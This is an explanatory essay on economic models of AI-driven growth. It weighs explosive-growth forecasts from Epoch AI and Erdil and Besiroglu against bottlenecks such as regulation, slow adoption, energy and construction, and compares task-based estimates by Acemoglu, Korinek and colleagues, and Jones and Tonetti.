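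The model has three connected parts:

1. **AI development.** Spending on chips, hardware research and software research increases "effective compute", which is the amount of computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
2. **Automation.** The more effective compute goes into training AI, the more tasks AI can do. Developers use the rest to run AI on those tasks, which adds digital workers.
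3. **The wider economy.** People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output. Some of it goes to consumption, and the rest pays for more capital, more chips and more research.

The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so human work remains essential until AI can do every task. Building capital quickly also costs extra.

The default run has world growth at 23% in 2027. Epoch AI considers this extremely unlikely, and presents the model as a source of general insights, not exact forecasts. It therefore tested three changes that make the model more cautious:

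- AI developers invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another one.

With all three cautious assumptions in place, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Epoch AI had expected the assumptions to make more difference.

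The investment results are even further from reality. In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for the Stargate data centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could soon do their work, even enormous spending to make that happen sooner would pay off. Weaker incentives for developers and uncertainty among investors together reduce the initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

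Epoch AI takes this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the model largely assumes that more computing power will soon automate most work. Investors who doubted that would have good reason to spend far less.

Four assumptions do most of the work:

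- **Enough computing power eventually automates every task.** This holds even in the cautious version, where investors fear that automation will stall but it never does. The tests therefore show how doubt affects the path to full automation, and can't show whether full automation is possible.
- **All tasks lie on one scale of difficulty.** The model doesn't separate physical work from mental work, although progress in robotics has been slower. It also leaves out shortages of training data.
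- **A single planner makes every investment decision.** The planner invests in whatever will most benefit consumers over time. Real companies compete, keep secrets and don't coordinate their spending.
- **Technology outside computing does not improve.** TFP is constant, so AI can't speed up medicine, materials science or any other research that would raise productivity generally.

The last of these makes the results more conservative. Epoch AI left out general research partly because including it makes growth accelerate towards infinity under many plausible settings, which makes the method for choosing the best investment plan hard to apply. Growth in the model therefore comes from adding capital and digital workers, as in the formula at the start of this section, although research keeps making the digital workers cheaper. Some AI researchers also call the model too cautious because it does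 not allow AI to improve its own software very quickly unless the whole economy grows at a similar pace.

### Can these models describe an economy nobody has seen?

At 30% growth, these models would be far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, but this affects some parts of the argument more than others.

The rule that capital grows by investment minus depreciation is an accounting identity, so it holds however fast the economy grows. The claim that output doubles when capital and AI workers double is less secure. Doubling a human population also doubles the number of consumers, but doubling the number of AI workers leaves the same people to find uses for twice as much output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people could consume far more without any new inventions, since raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times. This is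 a good answer to the worry that people would run out of things to want, but it doesn't show that companies could build houses, power stations and robot factories fast enough to supply them.

The estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, r, is also uncertain because it is based on human researchers. If fixed resources don't matter, a is 1 and any r above zero is enough for growth to accelerate, but the value of r has a large effect on timing. In the economy that took 45 years to reach 30% growth, lowering r from 0.32 to 0.1 would increase that to about 150 years.

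A model that economists chose because it produces steady growth is weak evidence that growth would stay steady after automation. Trammell and Korinek argue that economists have paid little attention to explosive growth because they usually study only models that match the steady growth of the past two centuries. Even Aghion and colleagues, who take AI's potential seriously, spend less time on research in which machines easily replace people, partly because it leads so readily to explosive growth.

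Erdil and Besiroglu stress that many kinds of growth model produce explosive growth, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the models share the assumption that machines can replace nearly all labour at a low enough cost. If that assumption fails, they could all be wrong. Epoch AI also lists calibrating its own model with real-world data as work still to do.

Given these models, it is hard to believe both that AI will do nearly every job for a small fraction of what people cost and that growth will stay near 2%. Anyone who believes both would have to explain what would stop people from investing in more AI workers, or stop those workers from adding to output. Doubts about whether AI will become that capable or that cheap are easier to defend, since a tenfold higher cost is enough to cut growth from 30% to 6%.

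The accumulation argument could be tested directly in an economy where AI and robots could do almost any job for about $15,000 each and people kept investing a fifth of their output. If, after a decade, a dollar of capital still produced only about 30 cents a year, the argument would have failed.

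## Regulation, slow adoption and physical limits as brakes on growth

Clancy accepts that growth models allow for explosive growth once AI can do nearly all human work. He doubts it would happen, because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's spread from task to task. In the Asterisk debate he mentions scarce metals, crops that need a season to grow, building permits, drug trials, professional licences and customers who want to deal with a person. He thinks no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he expects that together they would, because each holds back a different part of the economy.

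Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth and estimate the chance that each proposed obstacle would block it if AI could replace human labour.

| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation limits the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% |
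| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer what other people make | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit production | 1–10% |

Each of these nine chances looks small, but if the obstacles were independent, the chance that none blocked explosive growth would be only 57% using the low end of every range and 9% using the high end. Clancy's own estimate of 10 to 20% falls between the two.

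Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at 33 to 66% because they don't think the obstacles are independent. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help with most of the obstacles at once. Much of their disagreement with Clancy therefore depends on how many obstacles AI could remove.

### Slow adoption

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to pay off. Edison built his first power stations in 1881, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David (1990) reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that motors overtook steam in factories by 1920 and supplied about 78% of the power by 1929.

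Devine explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to rows of machines. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else, so all the shafts and belts still turned when only a few machines were in use. The larger gains came after manufacturers gave machines their own motors and reorganised the work. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

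Factories also had to wait for other people's inventions. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that manufacturers that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, and links delays in electrification to power transmission and financial markets.

Computers spread slowly too. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's paper, puts adoption at roughly 10% of firms in 1990, 20 years after the microprocessor. Will Rinehart, writing for AEI, says that tractors took 20 years to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt and automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace human operators.

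Besiroglu replies that those machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them. AI that could do whatever a person does could take over many jobs without new buildings or workflows. This is a good reply for AI of that kind, which could join a firm much as a new employee does, but it is weaker for AI that does half of a job, since the firm must then reorganise the other half.

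Fast early adoption of AI doesn't show that most of its economic benefits will come soon. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* calls the spread of AI extraordinarily fast and says that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far. But most of the benefit of electricity came decades after mill owners first connected electric motors to their old shafts.

Slow adoption lowers the peak growth rate if AI brings a one-time rise in output. If the hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier example took 30 years, growth would average only 17% a year. Electricity took about that long to go from under 5% to 78% of factory power. If growth comes from building ever more AI workers, slow adoption mainly delays it.

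Erdil and Besiroglu add that even slow automation could end in a burst of growth, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable. Under the same example's assumptions, if AI took over 1% of today's tasks each year, output would grow by 2% in the first year, 4% in the year after AI reached half of the tasks, and 23% in the year after it reached 90%. The burst never comes if AI remains unable to do some tasks, so Clancy doesn't count on it.

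### Regulation and liability

Governments could limit the size of AI training runs, ban AI from certain jobs, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Many existing rules that don't mention AI would also slow automation. Clancy points out that American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, drug companies must run clinical trials, and lawyers, accountants and plumbers need licences.

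Liability can have the same effect. Suppose a doctor takes 20 minutes to read a scan. AI can read it in a second, but the hospital pays for any mistake, so it has the doctor spend five minutes checking each result. Each doctor then handles four times as many scans, and more computers can't raise that number.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people must still do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one third. By their formula, output would still rise eightfold. It would grow 23% a year if the rise took ten years, but only 11% a year if it took 20.

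Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification. He thinks AI would be harder to restrain because it is worth much more, and because training costs fall by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, so governments would have to monitor far more people.

He and Erdil also cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country, and the government eventually gave up. But those bans didn't restrict the use of machines in England's own mills. Rules about use are easier to enforce because, for example, a court can see who is arguing a case. Low training costs don't help a company that can't legally sell the service.

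The stronger reply is that restrictions would have to be nearly worldwide to prevent explosive growth. Suppose a country that produces a fifth of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year, while all other countries forbade it and grew by 2%. World growth would be only 7.6% at first, but would pass 20% after about eight years as the fast-growing country's share of world output rose. This assumes the country could get the materials and equipment it needed without the others. Regulation that varies between countries is therefore more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, but lasting rules in all the large economies could keep peak growth low.

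AI could shorten some of the wait for approval by preparing applications or running safety tests, but it can't force a planning council or a parliament to agree. Besiroglu suggests that the people who profit from AI might gain enough political power to change the rules, and that automation could weaken workers' influence. Clancy objects that this assumes AI has already become very powerful despite the bottlenecks. A forecast that growth will overcome regulation therefore depends partly on predictions about politics, which growth models do little to inform.

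### Energy, materials, construction and time

Even a fully automated economy needs land, power and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to make a rough first estimate of a 40% chance that growth will meet another bottleneck before it speeds up tenfold. After farming began, the growth rate rose about thirtyfold before slow population growth became a bottleneck, and the estimate is based on bottlenecks appearing about that often. Erdil and Besiroglu lower the figure, partly because replacing people with AI workers could produce a burst of growth even if a bottleneck came later.

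The ultimate physical limits are far away. On their figures, people could use about a thousand times as much energy as they do now before matching the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and built-up land covers 1.5% of the habitable area. If energy and land use grew as fast as output, 30% growth could continue for 26 years before reaching the energy limit and 16 years before reaching the land limit. The land limit would come sooner in practice, because the calculation assumes that cities could replace every farm and forest. These limits would eventually end explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from lasting a decade.

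Construction speed is a more immediate problem. According to Devine's figures, the energy used per unit of American output fell by about 1% a year between 1920 and 1980. The table shows how fast energy use would have to grow to support 30% output growth if energy efficiency improved at that rate or at faster ones.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use after 10 years (today = 1) |
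|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 12 |
| 5% | 24% | 8 |
| 10% | 17% | 5 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.5 |

In Devine's data, which run from 1890 to 1980, the fastest growth in American energy use over any five-year interval was 8.5% a year, from 1900 to 1905. At the historical rate of improvement, explosive growth would require energy use to grow more than three times that fast, worldwide and for years.

Erdil and Besiroglu put world energy use at about 40 trillion watts. Even at half that figure, growth of 29% would add nearly 6 trillion watts in the first year, enough to supply 5,700 one-gigawatt data centres.

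Construction in general would also have to speed up. If the American capital stock of $70 trillion grew by 30% in a year, net investment that year would be $21 trillion, or 42 times the planned cost of the whole Stargate project. Less investment would be enough if cheap AI workers got more output from each factory, but even a quarter of that amount would equal about ten Stargates a year in the United States alone.

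Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in single years, so explosive growth would only need to be twice as fast as the best rate on record, and AI would help. But China's growth was catch-up growth, and nobody has yet built robots that can build power stations without people.

Growth can also come from making products better instead of making more of them. Erdil told Understanding AI that planes might become much more comfortable without becoming much faster. A more comfortable flight need not use more fuel, so such growth would lower the energy needed per unit of output. To keep energy growth near 4% this way, efficiency would still have to improve about 20 times as fast as it did between 1920 and 1980.

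Besiroglu would accept a raw material as a serious bottleneck if it were vital to the economy, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and impossible to supply in, say, ten times today's quantity. These tests are reasonable for a metal but less suited to construction, where the difficulty is how quickly supply can grow. A tenfold increase that takes 30 years is too slow to support 30% annual growth.

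Experiments also take time. Clancy notes that researchers have to wait for diseases to progress and rockets to be built. Besiroglu suggests launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, choosing more informative experiments, and replacing some tests with simulations. This would work well for rockets but would help less with a drug meant to prevent a disease that takes five years to appear, because a thousand simultaneous trials would still last five years. At 30% growth a year, the economy would nearly quadruple in that time. Slow experiments would hold back new technology, but not growth from building more of what already exists.

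Clancy also worries that AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because the data don't exist until somebody does the work. The delay could be long, but it would happen only once for each job. After one machine had learned to wire a house, its owner could copy the skill to a million other machines.

Limits on construction lower the peak growth rate for as long as they last. AI could loosen these limits by designing better power plants and operating the machines that build them, but it can't add land to the planet or make an illness that takes five years to develop appear in a month.

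### Services that people want from people

Some services are valuable because a person provides them. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Clancy's examples are concerts and in-person teaching. Understanding AI adds childcare and baristas, since machines can already make excellent coffee.

Total growth slows when people spend much of their income on human services that don't grow. If they spend half their income on these services, everything else has to grow by 60% a year for total output to grow by 30%. If they spend 80%, everything else has to grow by 150%. Korinek expects goods that only humans can produce to become relatively more expensive, which would probably raise the share. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites evidence from American history that uneven innovation across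 industries has already slowed total productivity growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the share of tasks protected from automation is likely to be small. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of today's tasks, but no one has tested this guess against how people behave when good AI services are available. Output could then rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before human services held it back, assuming an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between goods and practically unlimited AI output of everything else.

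They also reply that AI systems might one day own property and buy things themselves, without caring whether a human made them. Their other reply is that even if measured output grew slowly, computer production or military strength could still grow explosively. That may be important for other reasons, but in making this reply they concede the forecast about output.

A preference for human services is the hardest brake for AI to loosen, because better machines don't satisfy it. It would lower the growth rate permanently, though perhaps only after a large burst of growth. So Erdil and Besiroglu's low estimate of 1 to 10% is reasonable for a single explosive decade, but it is little evidence on whether such growth could last for fifty years.

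### Two wider objections

Rinehart calls explosive growth "science fiction", although he expects human-level AI in his lifetime. He argues that such growth requires AI to spread without friction, with no wait for data centre permits and companies changing their methods immediately. This overstates what the models need. In the previous section's example, delays in investment cut growth from 30% to 18%, which is below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth but still many times the usual rate. Rinehart's objection is stronger against Epoch AI's GATE model, which Epoch AI acknowledges doesn't explicitly model the diffusion of new technology.

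The economist Samuel Hammond considers the growth models useful as thought experiments but limited in their method. Understanding AI quotes him calling even 3% growth at the frontier a "herculean task" and saying that you can't cure cancer twice. One-time gains can arrive quickly, but they do limit how long fast growth can last. Erdil largely agrees, and suggests that explosive growth might mean reaching the limits much sooner and then stagnating.

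Clancy shares Hammond's doubt that pure reasoning can predict such an unfamiliar economy. If it can't, he suspects that adding a great deal of intelligence to the economy might also achieve less than enthusiasts expect. This is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but not for a confident forecast of 2% growth.

Regulation, slow adoption and physical limits together make annual growth of 10 to 20% more plausible than 30%, even if AI can do almost any job. Construction is the most serious obstacle to a sudden jump, because every additional AI worker needs equipment and power. This argument would be much weaker if a large economy let AI work unsupervised in medicine and law, expanded its energy supply by more than 15% a year for five years, and grew faster each year during that period.

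## Task-by-task estimates of AI's effect on output

Clancy's bottlenecks concern AI that could do almost any job, but most published forecasts are about AI that does only some of the work. Economists usually make these forecasts by estimating how many tasks AI will take on and how much it will save on each, then multiplying the two. This method has produced both the lowest forecast in Cunningham's collection and one of the highest.

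### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an economy spends 5% of its resources on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The software frees 1% of the economy's resources to make other things, so TFP rises by about 1%. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this multiplication works for small improvements of any kind:

gain in TFP ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

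In a competitive economy, this calculation can ignore the way cheaper bookkeeping changes prices and moves workers between jobs. Firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them to another use that is nearly as good hardly changes total output. Only the direct saving counts, whether the software replaces the bookkeeper or helps her work faster.

### Acemoglu's calculation

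Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to the AI that he expects American firms to use within ten years.

| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of about 19,000 tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of these that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments |
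| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | National accounts |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| **Gain in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | 4.6% × 14.4% |

Eloundou and colleagues produced the ratings by asking GPT-4 how much of each task AI could do, including with software that nobody had built yet. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. In the two experiments, office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40% less time, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour.

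The 0.71% that AI Frontiers uses comes from the working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. If capital grows in proportion, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 1.16% higher after ten years, and his highest estimate is 1.56%.

The estimated TFP gain stays small under more generous assumptions. Including a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI tool finished a job 56% faster, would raise it to 0.89%. If AI became cheaper quickly, 30% of exposed tasks might be profitable to do with AI instead of 23%, which would raise the gain to about 0.9%. Both changes together give about 1.2%.

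Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Boiling an egg is easy, since anyone can see whether it worked. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many things could explain it and there is no large set of correct answers to learn from. AI therefore has to copy doctors, and tends to end up about as good as the average one. Acemoglu classifies about 27% of exposed tasks as hard and guesses that AI saves only 7% of labour costs on them, half the gain in the customer service experiment. This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

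Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, but he leaves out two effects that would raise it. He excludes transformed science because he doesn't expect AI to bring it about within ten years. He also excludes useful new kinds of work, although he accepts that they could add more to output than the cost savings do. The figure therefore covers only what AI saves on existing work, and a reader who expects AI to speed up invention has no reason to treat it as an upper bound.

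### Larger inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, or about 7% over ten years. That is ten times his result, though neither estimate depends on anything close to human-level AI. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4% per task, AI would have to take on nearly half of all tasks to produce this gain. If it saved twice as much per task, about a quarter would be enough.

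The next table shows what the formula gives for a wider range of inputs, with labour's share of costs at 53.5% throughout.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving in labour costs | TFP gain over ten years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 27% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 54% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 53.5% | 4.4% |

In the last row, machines do all human work at no cost, yet TFP rises by only about 50% and then stops. That can't be right, because such an economy could add to its workforce by investing, as in the AK model, and would keep growing. The formula fails here because it describes small changes, and automating all work is as large a change as possible.

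### Why the formula fails for large changes

The formula holds each task's share of total spending fixed. A small saving barely changes that share, but a large one can change it a lot. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, the share falls as the task becomes cheaper, as it did for clothing, so further savings matter less. If the elasticity is above one, the share rises and further savings matter more.

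Take a task that starts with 10% of spending. The table shows how much total productivity rises as AI makes the task cheaper.

| How many times cheaper the task becomes | Gain if its share stays at 10% | Gain if the elasticity is 0.5 | Gain if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 90% |
| 100 | 58% | 21% | 990% |

The elasticity hardly matters in the first row but matters more than anything else by the last. With an elasticity of 0.5, total productivity could never rise by more than 23%, even if the task became free. Assuming a fixed share therefore overstates the value of large savings when human tasks are weak links, so correcting that assumption doesn't always help the optimists' case.

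The theorem also takes the amount of capital as given. Acemoglu adjusts for investment afterwards, which is reasonable if AI takes over few tasks. If machines do most of the work, investment becomes the main source of growth and this adjustment is not enough. His own model allows for this possibility, since output can be used to make machines that produce more output, and he has to add a condition to stop output from becoming infinite.

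The formula is accurate for cost savings as small as 14.4% on 4.6% of tasks, so anyone who rejects Acemoglu's answer has to reject his inputs or point to something he left out.

### Korinek and Suh's moving frontier

Korinek and Suh also divide work into tasks, but they rank the tasks by difficulty and assume that AI can do harder ones as it improves. Acemoglu in effect picks one point in this ranking and adds up the savings from the tasks below it. In the scenario behind the 18% figure, AI can do every task within 20 years.

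Growth rises only moderately at first and speeds up near the end, because the last tasks that AI takes over are the most valuable, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example of slow automation. Once AI has taken over every task, the economy grows as in the AK model. For example, it would grow by 18% a year if it saved half of its output, produced 46 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and lost 5% of its capital to wear each year.

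Acemoglu reports that output doubles in ten years in Korinek and Suh's baseline and quadruples in a more aggressive case. Average growth is then about 7% or 15% a year, which suggests that growth reaches the 18% rate only late in the process.

This approach avoids the main weakness of Hulten's theorem, since it can describe an economy in which AI does everything. But like the GATE model, it assumes that all tasks lie on one scale and that AI eventually reaches the top. If AI could write software and design bridges but couldn't look after a toddler, it might stay just short of the top for decades, and people would still be essential.

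### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a model by Korinek, the Stanford growth theorist Charles Jones, and colleagues (2026) that covers both low and high forecasts. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, compares the American economy in 2030 with the same economy without AI. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, as Acemoglu does.

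The table compares the three scenarios with Acemoglu's ten-year estimate.

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on these tasks | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
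| Gain in GDP | 1.16% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario gives nearly the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but several years sooner. In the extreme scenario, the gain is about 20 times as large, mainly because AI does 6.5 times as many tasks and the gain on each is two to three times as large. A slightly higher labour share accounts for most of the remaining difference. The choice of formula matters much less. In the substantial scenario, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, and the exact solution gives 2.9%.

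In the extreme scenario, GDP rises much more than TFP mainly because investment makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in what capital earns, rather than modeling saving decisions. If it rose by only 1%, GDP would be 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43% above that path.

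The extreme scenario's 15.4% growth rate applies only to the year before January 2030, and growth from mid-2026 averages about 10% a year. Both figures fall short of explosive growth. Such a boom would probably slow as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over, unless robots could also do the physical work. But the model leaves out robotics and most of the research feedback, and either could make growth faster than in the extreme scenario.

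Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these three scenarios and say that the evidence can't yet rule any of them out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is a useful record of public opinion, but most people have little basis for predicting what AI will do in 2030, and about 30% of respondents expected it to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

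Anthropic has an interest in the results, since a company that sells AI benefits when investors and governments expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek heads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI, and the estimate of how much work AI already reaches comes from use of its own model, Claude. But the assumptions are public, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers replace them with their own. Korinek and colleagues also chose starting values for the gain per task that are about a quarter of an earlier estimate from conversations with Claude, though the higher figure would have suited Anthropic better.

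The greater risk is that people will treat the extreme scenario as a prediction. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says that growth at this level would give governments options "unimaginable today", and that policymakers should "get ready to spend". Anthropic (2026) already treats sharing the gains, rather than producing growth, as the central challenge in its economic policy framework. Both statements make sense if the extreme scenario is likely, but the model can't show that it is.

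### Which of Acemoglu's inputs still hold

Adoption has moved faster than Acemoglu expected. He noted that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he doubted that this would change quickly among small and medium-sized firms. By late 2025, 18% of firms were using AI, according to Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite, and these firms employed 32% of workers. Firms can use AI without investing in it, but the increase is too large for that distinction alone to explain.

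Most of these firms use AI for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could do 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and they assume that people use it for a tenth of the work on those tasks. AI would then be doing 1.4% of all tasks, nearly a third of what Acemoglu expected after ten years. With their starting values for the gain per task, Hulten's formula implies that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4%, around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total. This gain is calculated from rough inputs rather than measured, and the one-tenth figure is a judgement.

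Acemoglu's weakest input is the share of exposed tasks that AI can do profitably, which he puts at 23%. That figure comes from computer vision, and he applied it to all AI because he had no other estimate. A factory that wants cameras to inspect its products has to set up a system for that purpose, while an office worker can ask a chatbot to draft a letter at almost no extra cost. The profitable share is therefore probably higher for language models.

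Acemoglu's 20% figure for exposed tasks is also cautious. It is at the bottom of the 20 to 50% range that Korinek and colleagues take from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Those ratings date from a time when AI could do much less, and he excludes any task of which AI can do half or less.

The 27% cost saving has held up better. It comes from experiments with AI systems that are now several generations old, yet Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 26 to 36%, based on later trials and on firms that lead in using AI. The evidence that better AI can help with a wider range of work is so far clearer than the evidence that it saves more on each task. One of the boldest assumptions in the extreme scenario is that the saving will reach 55% by 2030.

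Acemoglu's point about adjustment costs also still holds. He cites research suggesting that the gains from digital technology can take 20 years to appear because firms first have to reorganise. This fits the history of electricity, and the need to reorganise would delay even large savings from AI.

Acemoglu's estimate was sound for the AI of 2023, but it now looks too low as a forecast for the decade. Correcting it doesn't lead to explosive growth. If AI reached half of all tasks and firms used it for 40% of the work on them, his cost saving would raise total factor productivity by about 2.9% over several years. Growth of 20 or 30% a year would require AI to go well beyond today's cognitive work, and estimates of savings on current tasks can't show whether it will.

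The share of tasks done with AI and the saving on each are a more direct test of these forecasts than GDP. If AI did 12% of American tasks by 2030 and saved a third of the labour cost on them, Acemoglu's estimate would be several times too low. If the share were still around 4%, the substantial and extreme scenarios would not have come true by the dates they set.

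## Jones and Tonetti's model of hard-to-automate tasks

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030, and Acemoglu looks only ten years ahead. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use a task-based model to study what happens if machines keep taking over work for decades. Theirs is the strongest formal case for a slow acceleration, because they accept much of what the optimists believe. In their model, machines improve without limit, automation speeds up research, and in one version machines end up doing everything. Growth accelerates, but if AI continues past patterns, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075.

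### How a weak link limits output

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in record cold. However good the rest of the shuttle was, it couldn't make up for a leaking seal. As Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts, the accident partly inspired an economic theory by Michael Kremer, whose work on population came up earlier. Jones and Tonetti's production function applies the same idea to a whole economy:

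Y = Z × [sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the task's importance, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3.

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1. Take a restaurant where cooking and serving each account for half of the costs:

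1/meals = 0.5/cooking + 0.5/serving

All three quantities start at 1. If the kitchen cooks twice as much and the waiters work as before, the restaurant serves a third more meals. If it cooks ten times as much, it serves 82% more. Even unlimited cooking only doubles the number of meals, because the waiters can't carry any more. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cooking would add just 35%. An elasticity below one makes every task essential, because if σ were one or higher, there would be no ceiling and one waiter could serve unlimited meals.

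Within a single task, by contrast, a machine can fully replace a worker. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so they automate a task when

machine's output ÷ cost of the machine ≥ worker's output ÷ wage

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and packs 20 boxes an hour, so each box costs $1. A machine that costs $30 an hour and packs 25 boxes is too expensive, at $1.20 a box. Once the machine can pack 30 boxes an hour, it also costs $1 a box, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at that point, but it gains later, when the machine packs 60 boxes an hour and a person would still pack about 20.

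The tasks that people still do then become more important. Economists call this effect **Baumol's cost disease**, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has risen because employers whose workers have become more productive compete to hire them. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with clothes. If the elasticity is below one, people spend a growing share of their income on the slowly improving tasks, and the economy's growth rate moves towards the rate at which those tasks improve.

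### When 90% of the work becomes free

Suppose AI makes the tasks behind 90% of an economy's costs completely free. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is

1/output = 0.9/automated tasks + 0.1/remaining tasks

When the quantity of automated tasks becomes unlimited, the first term on the right disappears, and output is ten times the quantity of remaining tasks. If the people and equipment on those remaining tasks stay the same, output rises tenfold.

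If the people and equipment that automation frees all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, output rises a hundredfold, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. At an elasticity of 0.2, output rises only 1.8-fold without this reallocation and 18-fold with it. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Elasticity 0.2, other inputs fixed | Elasticity 0.2, freed inputs move | Elasticity 0.5, other inputs fixed | Elasticity 0.5, freed inputs move |
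|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 316 | 100 | 10,000 |

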